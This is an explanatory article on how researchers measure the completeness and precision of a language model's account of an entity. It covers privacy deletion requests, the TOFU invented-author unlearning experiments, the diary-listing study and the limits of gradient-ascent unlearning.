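# Checking whether a language model's account of what it knows about an entity is complete

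## What would a complete account be, and what can it be checked against?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting it piece by piece. During training it learns many facts about people, companies, places and events. Users can ask for individual facts or for everything the model knows about, say, a particular person. The reply is a list, usually a fluent one, that doesn't show what is missing. Researchers who study privacy, factual accuracy and honesty in AI systems have each looked for ways to measure what such lists leave out.

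Suppose a woman in Lyon wants OpenAI to delete what ChatGPT's model holds about her. She asks ChatGPT for everything it knows about her and plans to attach the answer to her request. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks the requester for the personal details that appear in responses, links to the relevant chats, and reasons for removing the details. Her request will therefore cover only the details she has already got ChatGPT to produce. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person can specify the details she wants deleted but cannot observe which ones the model memorised. Her list may omit details the model can still produce and include others it never learned.

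The company may be unable to help her. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) describes a complaint that noyb, a privacy organisation, filed in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. He had asked OpenAI for the data it processed about him. According to noyb, OpenAI disclosed none of it and told him it could block the birthday only by blocking everything about him.

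### How a model comes to hold facts

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that computes with them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* outlines the usual training process. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Grammar is enough to predict some words, but others depend on facts. For example, a model will do better at continuing "The capital of France is" if its weights favour "Paris". The weights thus come to hold facts as a by-product of prediction, and researchers call the result parametric knowledge. The term excludes anything in the model's prompt or found by searching the web. ChatGPT sometimes searches, so part of what the woman in Lyon reads may come from a page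 it found seconds earlier.

Developers call this long first stage pretraining. They then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of texts, for example to make it follow instructions or decline certain requests. Many of the experiments on completeness also use fine-tuning to put new facts into a model, though it is an imperfect way to do so. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which models learned new facts slowly and began to invent others, and research suggesting that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

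A model also doesn't keep everything in its training text. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents a set of tools for tracing facts from training text into a model, compares a model's knowledge at intervals of 20,000 training steps. The model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout, losing some whose subject and answer had appeared together more than a thousand times and learning others where they had appeared together ten times or fewer. Even a full copy of the training text would therefore be a poor guide to what the finished model knows.

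Answers vary because, at each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it draws one using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token; at zero, it should always pick the most likely one. One early pick can change everything after it, since a biography that opens with a person's job will run differently from one that opens with her birthplace. In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write down its knowledge of ancient Babylon, a television sitcom and the German stock index, ten times each at temperature zero. Runs on the same topic produced similar numbers of named entities, but on average only 33 to 51 per cent of the names that appeared in either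 of two runs appeared in both with identical wording. Some of that gap comes from phrasing, since one run may have "Marduk Temple" where another has "Temple of Marduk". Counting close matches in meaning raised agreement to between 58 and 69 per cent.

Models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present plausible but untrue statements as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one from others and has little basis for an answer if it met the date once or never in training. They show that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts after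 pretraining. Later training often fails to fix this because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, most tests give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess may earn some.

This means that a list of facts about a private person, whose details may have appeared online once or twice, can be too long as well as too short. It may also mix true and false details. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen describes how ChatGPT made up a story that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, and mixed it with real details of his life.

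### Why there is no index to look up

OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases". Unlike a database, a model's weights contain no record for each entity that someone could print out. Recent work on where models store facts makes it doubtful that anyone could compile such a record by inspecting the weights.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for the smallest set of layers (a model's successive stages of processing) that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". In the two models they examined, the set usually contained several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, a second set of layers could do the same job, so the fact had no single location in the model.

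Whether a model produces a fact also depends on the form of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of one model's training and tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model used one store of facts for all six formats, a fact it could produce in one format should also appear in any other format it had broadly mastered. In 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 cases that could test this prediction, the fact did not appear when it should have. In other models, they found small groups of components whose removal damaged a fact in one format but left it almost intact in the rest. A wrong answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

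The nearest thing to an index of what a model knows is a large collection of its answers. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 about one entity, then about the entities named in its answer, and so on, until they had 100 million statements. This cost $14,000. The collection is still missing whatever the model left out of its answers.

### Coverage and precision

From here on, an entity is a person, organisation, place or topic, and an account is a model's answer to a request for everything it knows about an entity. A fact is one checkable statement, which researchers often write as subject, relation and object, as in (France, capital, Paris). Checking an account requires a second list of facts to compare it with, called the reference set.

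Coverage, which research papers usually call recall, is the share of the reference set that appears in the account. *LongRecall* (2025) uses F for the reference set and G for the set of statements that the model generated. Coverage is the number of facts in F that statements in G express or imply, divided by the size of F. Precision is the number of statements in G that match the reference set, divided by the size of G.

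For years most tests of factual accuracy measured only precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, so a model that wrote one true sentence about a statesman and stopped would get a perfect score. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) also measured coverage, the share of reference facts that a model states. It tested six models on 183 biographies, using facts extracted from Wikipedia. Coverage ranged from 3 to 11 per cent. Precision was hardly better, at 6 to 14 per cent, but most of the unmatched statements concerned things the retrieved passages didn't mention. Low precision can therefore mean that a model is inventing things or that the reference set is incomplete.

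Both numbers also depend on what counts as a match. Kim and colleagues required a single item in the model's list to contain all of a reference answer. One reference answer gave an author's full name and his birth in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The model's list linked him to Dhaka in one item and to Bangladesh in another, so neither item counted as a match. In more than half of the misses they inspected, the list contained at least one component of the missing answer.

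### Four states of a fact

When an account lacks a fact, the gap looks the same whatever caused it. The cause may be any of four quite different conditions.

A fact may be missing from the model's account because the model doesn't encode it. The training text may not have contained the fact, the model may not have learned it, or later training may have overwritten it. In these cases the omission is correct, and further questioning can produce only a guess.

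A model may encode a fact but be unable to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests for this difference. It counts a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the Wikipedia passage that preceded it, and as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may report that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first concert there. The strongest models in the study encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without writing out their reasoning before answering. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the figures for a private citizen could well be worse.

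The model states other facts only when asked for them specifically. It gives the woman's birthplace when asked a direct question, which names the attribute wanted, but omits it under free listing, where the user asks for everything without naming any attribute. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding one piece of information is a different task from retrieving many and recognising when the search is complete.

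Finally, a model may withhold a fact it can use because training has taught it to deny the fact or leave it out. For example, OpenAI trains its models to avoid answering requests for private or sensitive information about individuals. This protects the woman in Lyon from strangers, but it also means she cannot tell from a refusal to give her home address whether the weights contain it.

Which of these states a fact falls into depends on the test. "Not retrievable" means only that no question tried so far has retrieved the fact. *The Future of Facts* reports that the ability to recognise a fact and the ability to recall it emerge at different points in training, so a multiple-choice question may detect a fact that an open question misses.

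### The missing denominator

Coverage should be the number of facts in the model's account divided by the number of facts about the entity that its weights encode. Nobody knows the second number for a real entity, so evaluators substitute another reference set. If they use an encyclopedia article, they measure how much of the article the model reproduced. This is useful for judging a biography, but they learn little about what else the model could have said.

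A model's account can be checked against many kinds of reference. *VeriFact* (2025) takes its reference facts from human answers for questions from Reddit, and from the pooled correct statements of four language models for other questions. An earlier method set a target number of claims, the median that a group of models produced. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle, since the models' own habits then determine how much they are expected to write. Prepared questions have a related weakness, because they cover only the topics that the experimenter thought of in advance. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) calls this availability bias.

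Researchers have four main substitutes for the true total:

- Planted facts: train a model on facts about an invented entity, so that the experimenter holds the full list.
- Statistical estimates: use the overlap between repeated accounts to estimate how many facts have yet to appear.
- Probes: train small classifiers to read facts from a model's internal states, whether or not its answers contain them.
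- Recovery tests: after unlearning, which is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, try to bring that knowledge back without supplying it again.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers invent a harbour engineer and fine-tune a model on short texts that contain ten facts about her. They then ask the model for everything it knows about her, and it gives six statements. Four match the planted facts, and the other two, about a prize and a doctorate, do not. Coverage is 40 per cent (4 out of 10) and precision is 67 per cent (4 out of 6). Because the engineer does not exist, the prize and the doctorate must be hallucinations. If she were real, they might be true facts missing from the reference set.

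Next the researchers ask the model ten direct questions, one for each planted fact. It answers eight correctly, including those about the four facts it had already listed. Its list therefore covers 4 of the 8 facts it can give when asked, or 50 per cent. The other two facts may be absent from the weights, stored there but not retrievable, or withheld.

Two more checkers could assess the account. One knows the engineer and remembers five of the ten facts, including the four in the account. The other builds a reference set from the model's own correct statements.

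| Reference set | Facts in it | Of these, in the account | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything planted | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| What direct questions retrieve | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| What an acquaintance remembers | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| The account's own correct statements | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The account is the same in every row. The first figure measures how much of its training the model reported, and the second measures how much of what it could have told it did report. The third is misleadingly high because an acquaintance is likely to remember the prominent facts, which a model is also likely to list, so both lists tend to omit the obscure ones. The last figure is 100 per cent by construction.

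If the woman in Lyon used an account like this one as her deletion request, she would be asking the company to remove four true facts and two claims that its model made up while producing the account. Four other facts that the account left out would remain in the model, and anyone who asked the right question could still get them.

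## Can a model tell when it has listed everything it learned?

The model stopped after six statements about the harbour engineer, although it could correctly answer questions about four more planted facts. To stop at the right point, it needed some way to detect that those four were still missing. This differs from recognising whether it can answer a direct question, such as where the engineer was born. Researchers have studied that second ability much more.

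### Assessing one answer

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before they answered it. An extra component, trained on the model's internal state, gave better estimates than the model's own words. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, suspected that a component trained on one kind of task would do badly on others, so they tested models without one. They mixed 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, with 2,337 that can be answered from Wikipedia. GPT-4 scored 75 per cent at picking out the unanswerable ones, and two human volunteers averaged 85 per cent. We can learn little from this test about gaps in a model's memory, because the scoring counted an admission of ignorance on any answerable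 question as a mistake, even though GPT-4 answered only 43 per cent of those questions correctly.

The suspicion about training was largely right. Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, even on topics left out of the training. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training material, but on more distant questions they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not it was right. On those questions, a model that reliably picked the same wrong answer would therefore predict success.

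Results for leading commercial models are mixed. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the smallest gap. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models working as agents, so they were not answering from memory alone. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with an average stated confidence of 98.5 per cent, but 83 per cent were right.

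Another approach tests models by what they do rather than what they say about their confidence. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which a model can either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should pass those on and raise the team's score. Eight of eleven models did this on multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did on factual questions without answer options. Some failed because they passed too often or too rarely, so their scores didn't reflect how well they could tell which questions they would get wrong. A measure that adjusted for this found some self-knowledge in most of the models, but the highest result was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), which uses the same game, calls the ability "at least rudimentary".

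A model's internal state may indicate that it lacks a fact even when it answers anyway. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. A simple classifier, tried on three of the models, could separate known from unknown facts quite well by reading the model's internal state before it answered. The models' written answers were much less consistent. Llama-3.1 expressed doubt about 51.5 per cent of the facts it didn't know in Arabic, but only 5 per cent of those it didn't know in English.

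### The diary experiment

None of these tests measures how much a model knows about a topic. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) came close in *EpiK-Eval*. They fine-tuned models on 1,800 short invented stories, giving some models whole stories and others the stories cut into one-sentence documents. The models then had to recite a story and answer a question about it. Those trained on one-sentence documents did much worse, mostly because they got sentences wrong while reciting. But every one-sentence document had a title such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3", so the models never had to work out how many sentences a story had.

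In their 2025 experiment, Prato and colleagues removed that clue. They invented diarists who each wrote between one and eight entries. Each entry had a title, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 2", and one to eight lines recording details like the weather or Tom's mood. Each entry was a separate training document, and none included the total number of entries. The test was a single instruction: "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order." An answer counted as correct only if it contained the right number of entries and no errors.

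To teach the models the task, the training set also included the listing question and full answer for 90 per cent of the diarists, alongside every diary entry. The other 10 per cent of diarists were split between validation and the final test. With 32,000 diarists, a model therefore trained on 144,000 entries and 28,800 complete lists, and the final test covered 1,600 people whose entries it had seen only one at a time. When the researchers first tried teaching the entries and then the task, the models forgot the entries and overfitted to the example lists, but mixing the entries and lists in training solved this.

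They tested three families of openly available models, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, ranging from 7 million to about 3 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 64,000 diarists. Larger models generally did better, and so did models trained on more diarists, provided the models were large enough. The smallest OPT model peaked at 4,000 diarists and then declined, while the 125-million-parameter version kept improving up to 64,000. Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the two largest sets it was given.

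The models' mistakes were mostly in how many entries they listed. With 8,000 diarists, small OPT and Pythia models listed a seemingly random number, leaving some entries out or inventing extra ones, while larger ones usually listed the right number. Flan-T5 needed 32,000 diarists before its larger versions did the same. Surprisingly, models did no worse on diarists with eight entries than on those with one, and long entries were no more likely to contain errors than short ones.

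For comparison, the researchers merged each person's entries into one training document. Accuracy rose sharply in every case, and every Flan-T5 model became almost perfect. Flan-T5 could therefore memorise and reproduce the text, but it struggled to gather it from separate documents.

The researchers also trained one small model from each family twice on the 32,000-diarist set, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights. The table shows the share of test lists with no errors.

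| Model | Parameters | From pretrained weights | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 91.94% | 82.19% |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 21.56% | 45.50% |
| Flan-T5 Small | 77 million | 13.12% | 12.06% |

OPT-125M got about 1,471 of the 1,600 lists exactly right. A model that remembered every entry but chose at random how many to list, from one to eight, would get 12.5 per cent of the lists right, which is very close to Flan-T5 Small's score. The comparison isn't quite fair to the other two families, since OPT-125M is the largest of the three models. But on the largest sets, OPT-125M also beat a Pythia model with 160 million parameters by a wide margin.

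### Do these models know how much they know?

Prato and colleagues conclude that the successful models "know how much they know about these individuals", because otherwise they would sometimes list too few entries or too many. Part of this conclusion is hard to dispute, since OPT-125M's training data contained neither the test lists nor the totals, so it must have combined information from separate training documents.

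The model could have stopped at the right point without having learned the total, though. After writing out Tom's fourth entry, it would only have to judge whether a text called "Tom's Diary Entry 5" exists. If it trained on that text, the title should lead into something familiar, and if it didn't, the list can end. Repeating that judgement after each entry would produce a list of the right length. The numbered titles may therefore have let the model decide when to stop by judging one item at a time, which is the ability that the earlier tests measured.

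Another of their tests fits this explanation. They gave OPT and Pythia models the question and part of an answer, and let them continue. Given only the second entry, the models went on to the third and fourth. Given half of the first entry, they finished it and carried on. When the supplied text jumped from the first entry to the third, they continued with the fourth and did not go back for the second. The models had trouble only when the text gave the last entry followed by the first. They then wrote the second and third but later skipped some entries, including the last, which the text had already given.

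The models seem to have worked mainly from the most recent entry. A model that works this way can stop in the right place and still have skipped an entry. Readers can spot the omission when the entries are numbered, but not in an ordinary biography. Asking for the number of entries before asking for the entries themselves would help show whether a model has the total in advance. Prato and colleagues measured the number only from the models' lists.

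The results from random weights also fit poorly with that interpretation. That version of OPT-125M was trained only on diary entries and example lists, yet it still got 82 per cent of the lists right. It evidently learned to list and stop from the 28,800 examples, so the skill looks more like the result of extensive training on one task than a general awareness that language models acquire as they get larger.

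Prato and colleagues acknowledge that success on their diarists doesn't mean a model can gauge its knowledge of any topic, and that accuracy might fall with many more than eight documents. They also didn't check whether the models could still handle ordinary language after so much repetition of the diaries. The experiment establishes a narrower claim than its headline, which is that small models can learn, with thousands of examples, to collect numbered texts that they read separately and to stop after the last one.

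### Why stopping is hard

A model writes a list in the same way as any other text, one piece at a time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, express the probability of a particular list of k items as a product:

P(list) = P(item 1) × P(item 2, given item 1) × … × P(item k, given the items before it) × P(stop, given all k items)

The last factor is when the model stops listing. This depends on the request and what the model has written so far, without any check of the items it hasn't listed.

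One experiment took memory out of the task by showing models a list of whole numbers and a rule, such as "is even" or "is prime". In one version the model judged each number separately, and in the other it listed all the numbers that fitted. On a measure that combines coverage and precision, Qwen2.5-72B scored a perfect 1.00 when judging the numbers separately but only 0.79 when listing them. The model was shown every candidate and could classify each one correctly, so the loss came from producing the list in one go.

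These models answered immediately, whereas many current chatbots can reason before they reply. In a similar task with words, reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. A model that has the candidates in its prompt can go through them one by one. It has no such list of the facts in its weights, so reasoning may help it recall more of them without helping it tell when it has recalled them all.

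Asking a model to check its own list may not help much either. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys and asked models to find them. The models spotted wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions. A checker can read a wrong addition on the page, but to notice an omission it has to think of the missing item, which the model already failed to do when it wrote the list.

Tests on real facts also find partial lists. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, gave 34 models questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 per cent on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. As in the diaries, the length of the list made little difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the relevant Wikipedia page, its score rose from 34.6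 to 84.7 per cent, so it mostly had trouble recalling the facts, not writing them out as a list. But tests like this can't separate facts the model never learned from facts it knew and left out.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave all the documented answers to 52 per cent of the questions and only some to 45 per cent. A model that gives one date may not have learned the other, or it may have learned both but stop after giving one.

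Models still leave out correct answers when they are shown the possible ones. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) is a set of multiple-choice questions about genes, some with several correct options. On those questions, nearly all the models had higher precision (the share of their picks that were correct) than coverage (the share of correct options they picked).

### What would carry over to an ordinary chatbot

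The model may have learned the job of the woman in Lyon from a company page, her running times from a club newsletter and her street from an old planning notice. Some facts may appear five times in the training documents, in different words, and others once. They aren't numbered like a diarist's entries, so after listing four facts the model has no obvious "Entry 5" to check. It isn't even clear what would count as the last fact about her.

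An ordinary chatbot also lacks the practice that the diary models had. Its developer cannot write correct example lists for real people, because nobody knows which facts the model has learned about them. Fine-tuning on helpful answers probably teaches the model how long a biography should be, but that length depends on what readers want and has little to do with how much the model has learned about the person. A developer could plant invented people in the training text and train the model to list everything about them. This skill may not carry over to real people, since the self-assessment that Yax and colleagues trained was reliable only near its training material.

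The difference between merged and separate documents seems more likely to hold outside the experiment. A politician with a long encyclopedia article has many of her facts in one text, which a model may recall together. Facts about a private person are more often scattered across texts, and the diary models were much worse at collecting scattered facts. If chatbots share this weakness, their accounts will tend to be least complete for people who have no public page to check them against.

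The resuming test also suggests caution about the common practice of pasting a chatbot's earlier answer back in and asking it to continue. The diary models continued from the end of the text they received and did not fill earlier gaps. A chatbot may do better because it can follow an instruction to look for gaps, which the diary models never had to do. But if it adds nothing, the reason may be only that it found no natural continuation. Programs that question a model recursively face the opposite risk, that the answers never stop.

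Nobody seems to have published a replication of the diary experiment, either on the original models or on larger ones. Prato and colleagues would have liked to mix the diaries into the pretraining text of a much larger model and then include listing among the many tasks in its later training, but they didn't have the computing power. A version without numbers in the diary titles would be just as informative, because the model could no longer find the end of a list by checking whether the next number exists.

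## How much of what it was taught does a model report when asked for all of it?

A more realistic test than the diary experiment would plant facts in a model, teach it nothing about listing them, and then ask for everything. Unlearning methods need a list of facts or texts to remove, called a forget set, and Kim and colleagues ran a test like this to see whether the model itself could supply one. They asked a model about each of 20 invented authors after it had trained on 400 question-answer pairs about them. Five listings per author covered 34.5 per cent of the pairs, and follow-up questions raised this to 37.5 per cent.

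### The invented authors

The authors come from *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for which GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a trial run, the authors were very similar. Most were born in the 1970s, often in August, and their book titles often included "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from real books.

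They then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, making five passes through the set. Each question was given as the prompt, and the models were trained only on the answer. The training included no biography of an author or list of facts about one. Because the authors appear nowhere else, the experimenter has a complete record of what the models were taught about them.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. The benchmark gives the unlearning method a ready-made forget set. Maini and colleagues, who created TOFU, acknowledge that in practice someone would first have to find that set, and they leave that problem to others.

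### From a name to a list of facts

Kim and colleagues took up that problem with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, in a version fine-tuned on TOFU. Their procedure had five steps for each author:

1. The model received the author's name and an instruction to recall everything it remembered, including less common details, without speculating. It wrote five lists at a temperature of 0.7, which is high enough for the lists to differ.
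2. GPT-4o, a separate and more capable model, split the lists into single facts in the form subject, relation, object. Its instructions forbade it to add anything.
3. GPT-4o picked out facts that might have a further detail attached. If a list gave the title of a book, for instance, the detail could be its year of publication. The fine-tuned model then had to supply the detail or reply "UNKNOWN".
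4. GPT-4o turned the facts into questions and answers.
5. The fine-tuned model answered each question five more times. A small classifier estimated how likely each new answer was to contradict the original one, and the researchers dropped the pair if the average reached 0.7.

The last step checks consistency rather than truth, so a false statement stays in the final set if the model reliably repeats it. That makes sense for deletion, because the model would otherwise keep giving the statement to users. The researchers describe the follow-up as recursive, but their published algorithm asks for at most one further detail per fact and does not follow up on the replies. The whole procedure took about four minutes per author, including 22 seconds for the five listings and 90 seconds for the consistency check.

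### Coverage and precision at each stage

GPT-4o also judged the results. For each planted pair, software picked the three most similar pairs from the set under test, and GPT-4o decided whether any expressed the same fact. For comparison, the table includes two simpler ways of building a forget set, FreeRecall-QA and RWKU-style.

| Set of question-answer pairs | Size | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
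| Five listings | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| With follow-up questions | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| After the consistency check | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| FreeRecall-QA | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| The planted pairs themselves | 400 | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The bottom row should read 100 per cent, so the judge makes a few mistakes even when the wording is identical.

The listings covered 138 of the 400 planted pairs, and the follow-up questions added only 12. One likely reason is that the follow-ups ask for details of things already on the list, so if the model leaves out an author's second novel, no follow-up will ask about it. The rise in precision at this stage may be partly due to repetition, since each successful follow-up adds two pairs, and one of them asks again for the fact that prompted the follow-up.

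The consistency check removed 457 pairs, yet coverage rose by about one planted pair. Deleting pairs can't uncover a new fact, so the rise probably occurred because, with fewer candidates, the matching pair was more often among the three shown to the judge. The check also removed correct pairs. By the judge's count, the number that matched a planted fact fell from about 172 to 129. A stricter threshold of 0.5 raised precision to 46.4 per cent but lowered coverage to 34.9 per cent.

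The choice of splitter matters little. GPT-4o did the splitting and the question writing and could have lost facts in the process, but coverage was 37.4 and 35.0 per cent when two small open models replaced it.

### What the two comparison sets measure

FreeRecall-QA comes from a single prompt that asks for as many question-answer pairs about the person as possible. Kim and colleagues say only that "a pre-trained LLM" produced the pairs. They use "pre-trained" elsewhere for the model that had learned about the TOFU authors, so it may well be the same one. If it was a model that had never been trained on those authors, its coverage of 17.7 per cent would come entirely from guessing. The prompt also required single values as answers, which puts them at a disadvantage when they are compared with reference answers written as full sentences. For these reasons, the figure is a poor second estimate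 of how much a model lists.

The RWKU-style set follows *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for making models forget 200 famous people. Jin, Cao and colleagues had the model write short biographies of each person and questions about them, and used these as the forget set. They used GPT-4 and Wikipedia only for the test questions. Kim and colleagues also describe the RWKU method as prompting the model under study. It could hardly work any other way for invented authors, who have no Wikipedia pages.

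The resulting 4,000 pairs cover fewer planted facts than the 300 that survived the consistency check. This is because the sample questions are about things like Jaime Vasquez's writing style and greatest literary influence, while the planted pairs are about who his parents are and where he lives. A model can therefore write at great length about an entity and still report very little of what it learned.

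### The same facts under direct questioning

When the researchers put the planted questions to the same model directly, it scored 0.979 on ROUGE-L recall. This measure takes the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, and divides its length by the length of the reference answer. The model was therefore reproducing the planted answers almost word for word. This score and the 38 per cent measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that the model reported well under half of what it could say.

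ROUGE-L gives a lot of credit to wrong answers. One planted answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." An answer that ended with "Romance" instead would still match eight of the ten words and score 0.8. This helps explain why Maini and colleagues measured 0.364 for Llama-2-7B before it had learned anything about the authors. The coverage judge gave credit only when both the attribute and its value matched.

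The direct questions were also the exact prompts used in training. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the same base model on TOFU and also measured a ROUGE-L of 0.979. But the model picked a reworded correct answer from among altered ones only 65.5 per cent of the time. Part of the near-perfect score therefore reflects memory for particular sentences.

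Some of the questions include facts that the model would have to produce itself if asked to list what it knows. For example, one asks for the name of a celebrated LGBTQ+ author from Santiago, Chile, known for true crime. The question already includes the city and the genre, so the model only has to supply the name.

A fair comparison would use newly worded questions about each individual fact, and the same judge would grade those answers and the lists. Kim and colleagues didn't do this, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

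### Why 38 per cent is too low, and may also be too high

The 38 per cent figure is an underestimate because Kim and colleagues used a strict matching rule, under which the model got no credit for the author born in Dhaka. More than half of the roughly 249 misses had at least one component present. If all of those counted as full matches, coverage would be about 69 per cent or higher.

Counting partial matches as full answers would be too generous. One planted answer is that Behrouz Rohani was born in Tehran, Iran. The model's set lists Tehran as his home, links him to Iran, and gives his occupation as author, but omits his birthplace. The true coverage must lie between the strict count and the generous one, but nobody has scored the facts individually to find it. The strict rule also lowers precision, since a correct fragment such as Rohani's link to Iran may match no planted pair.

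Even on the generous count, the listings seem to leave out things that the model could say. If every wrong answer to a direct question still scored 0.8, as "Romance" would, a ROUGE-L of 0.979 would mean that about one answer in ten was wrong. The model could then answer roughly 90 per cent of the questions in their trained wording. That is well above 69 per cent, though the gap is far smaller than the gap between 90 and 38 per cent.

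Some omissions matter less than others. For example, one planted question is about what is next for an author called Raven Marais, and the answer is that Marais "continues to experiment and push boundaries". A biography could reasonably leave that out.

Guessing, on the other hand, can raise the number of matches. GPT-4 chose each author's name to suit the place of birth, and all 200 people are authors. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the procedure recovered her birthplace, Taipei, Taiwan, and her occupation. A model that had never heard of her might have guessed Taiwan from her name, and "author" is a natural guess when the prompt invites a biography. Running the same listings on the original Llama model, before it learned about these authors, would show how many matches come from guessing. The published results don't include this control.

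It is also unclear how far the figure applies to other models and to real people. The model was small even for 2023, and it learned about the TOFU authors only from fixed questions and answers. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also have models list what they know about an entity. They observe that the lists for TOFU authors are often "sparse and weakly connected", because these authors have few links to anything else in the model. They expect famous people to be easier. A private citizen who appears on two or three web pages may be closer to a TOFU author in this respect.

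### What happens to the facts left out of a deletion request

An incomplete list would do little harm if unlearning the facts in a request also removed everything else about the person. Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 authors by dividing 15 of the pairs about each into three groups of five. Of these groups, the model learned only the first and second, and the deletion request included only the first and third. The model also learned all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors, none of which were in the request.

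They used gradient ascent for the unlearning. This reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the answers in the forget set less likely. The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answers, adjusted for their length, before unlearning and after 60 steps. The third column shows the result when the request contained only learned facts, and the fourth when it also contained the facts the model had never learned.

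| Facts tested | Before | Request with learned facts only | Request with unlearned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned, left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

With the first kind of request, the score for the requested answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. The score for omitted facts about the same people fell to 0.624, close to the 0.658 for authors unrelated to the request. Nearly all of the decline on omitted facts therefore came from general damage to the model, not from forgetting those people in particular.

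A short calculation explains the pattern. The loss on a set of facts measures how badly the model predicts the answers. For one small step of gradient ascent on a forget set F, the change in the loss on any other set D is approximately

change in loss on D ≈ η × ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

Here η is the size of the step, and g_F is the gradient for F, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss on F fastest. The brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive if raising the loss on F also tends to raise it on D. If the two gradients are at right angles, the inner product is zero and the step does not raise the loss on D.

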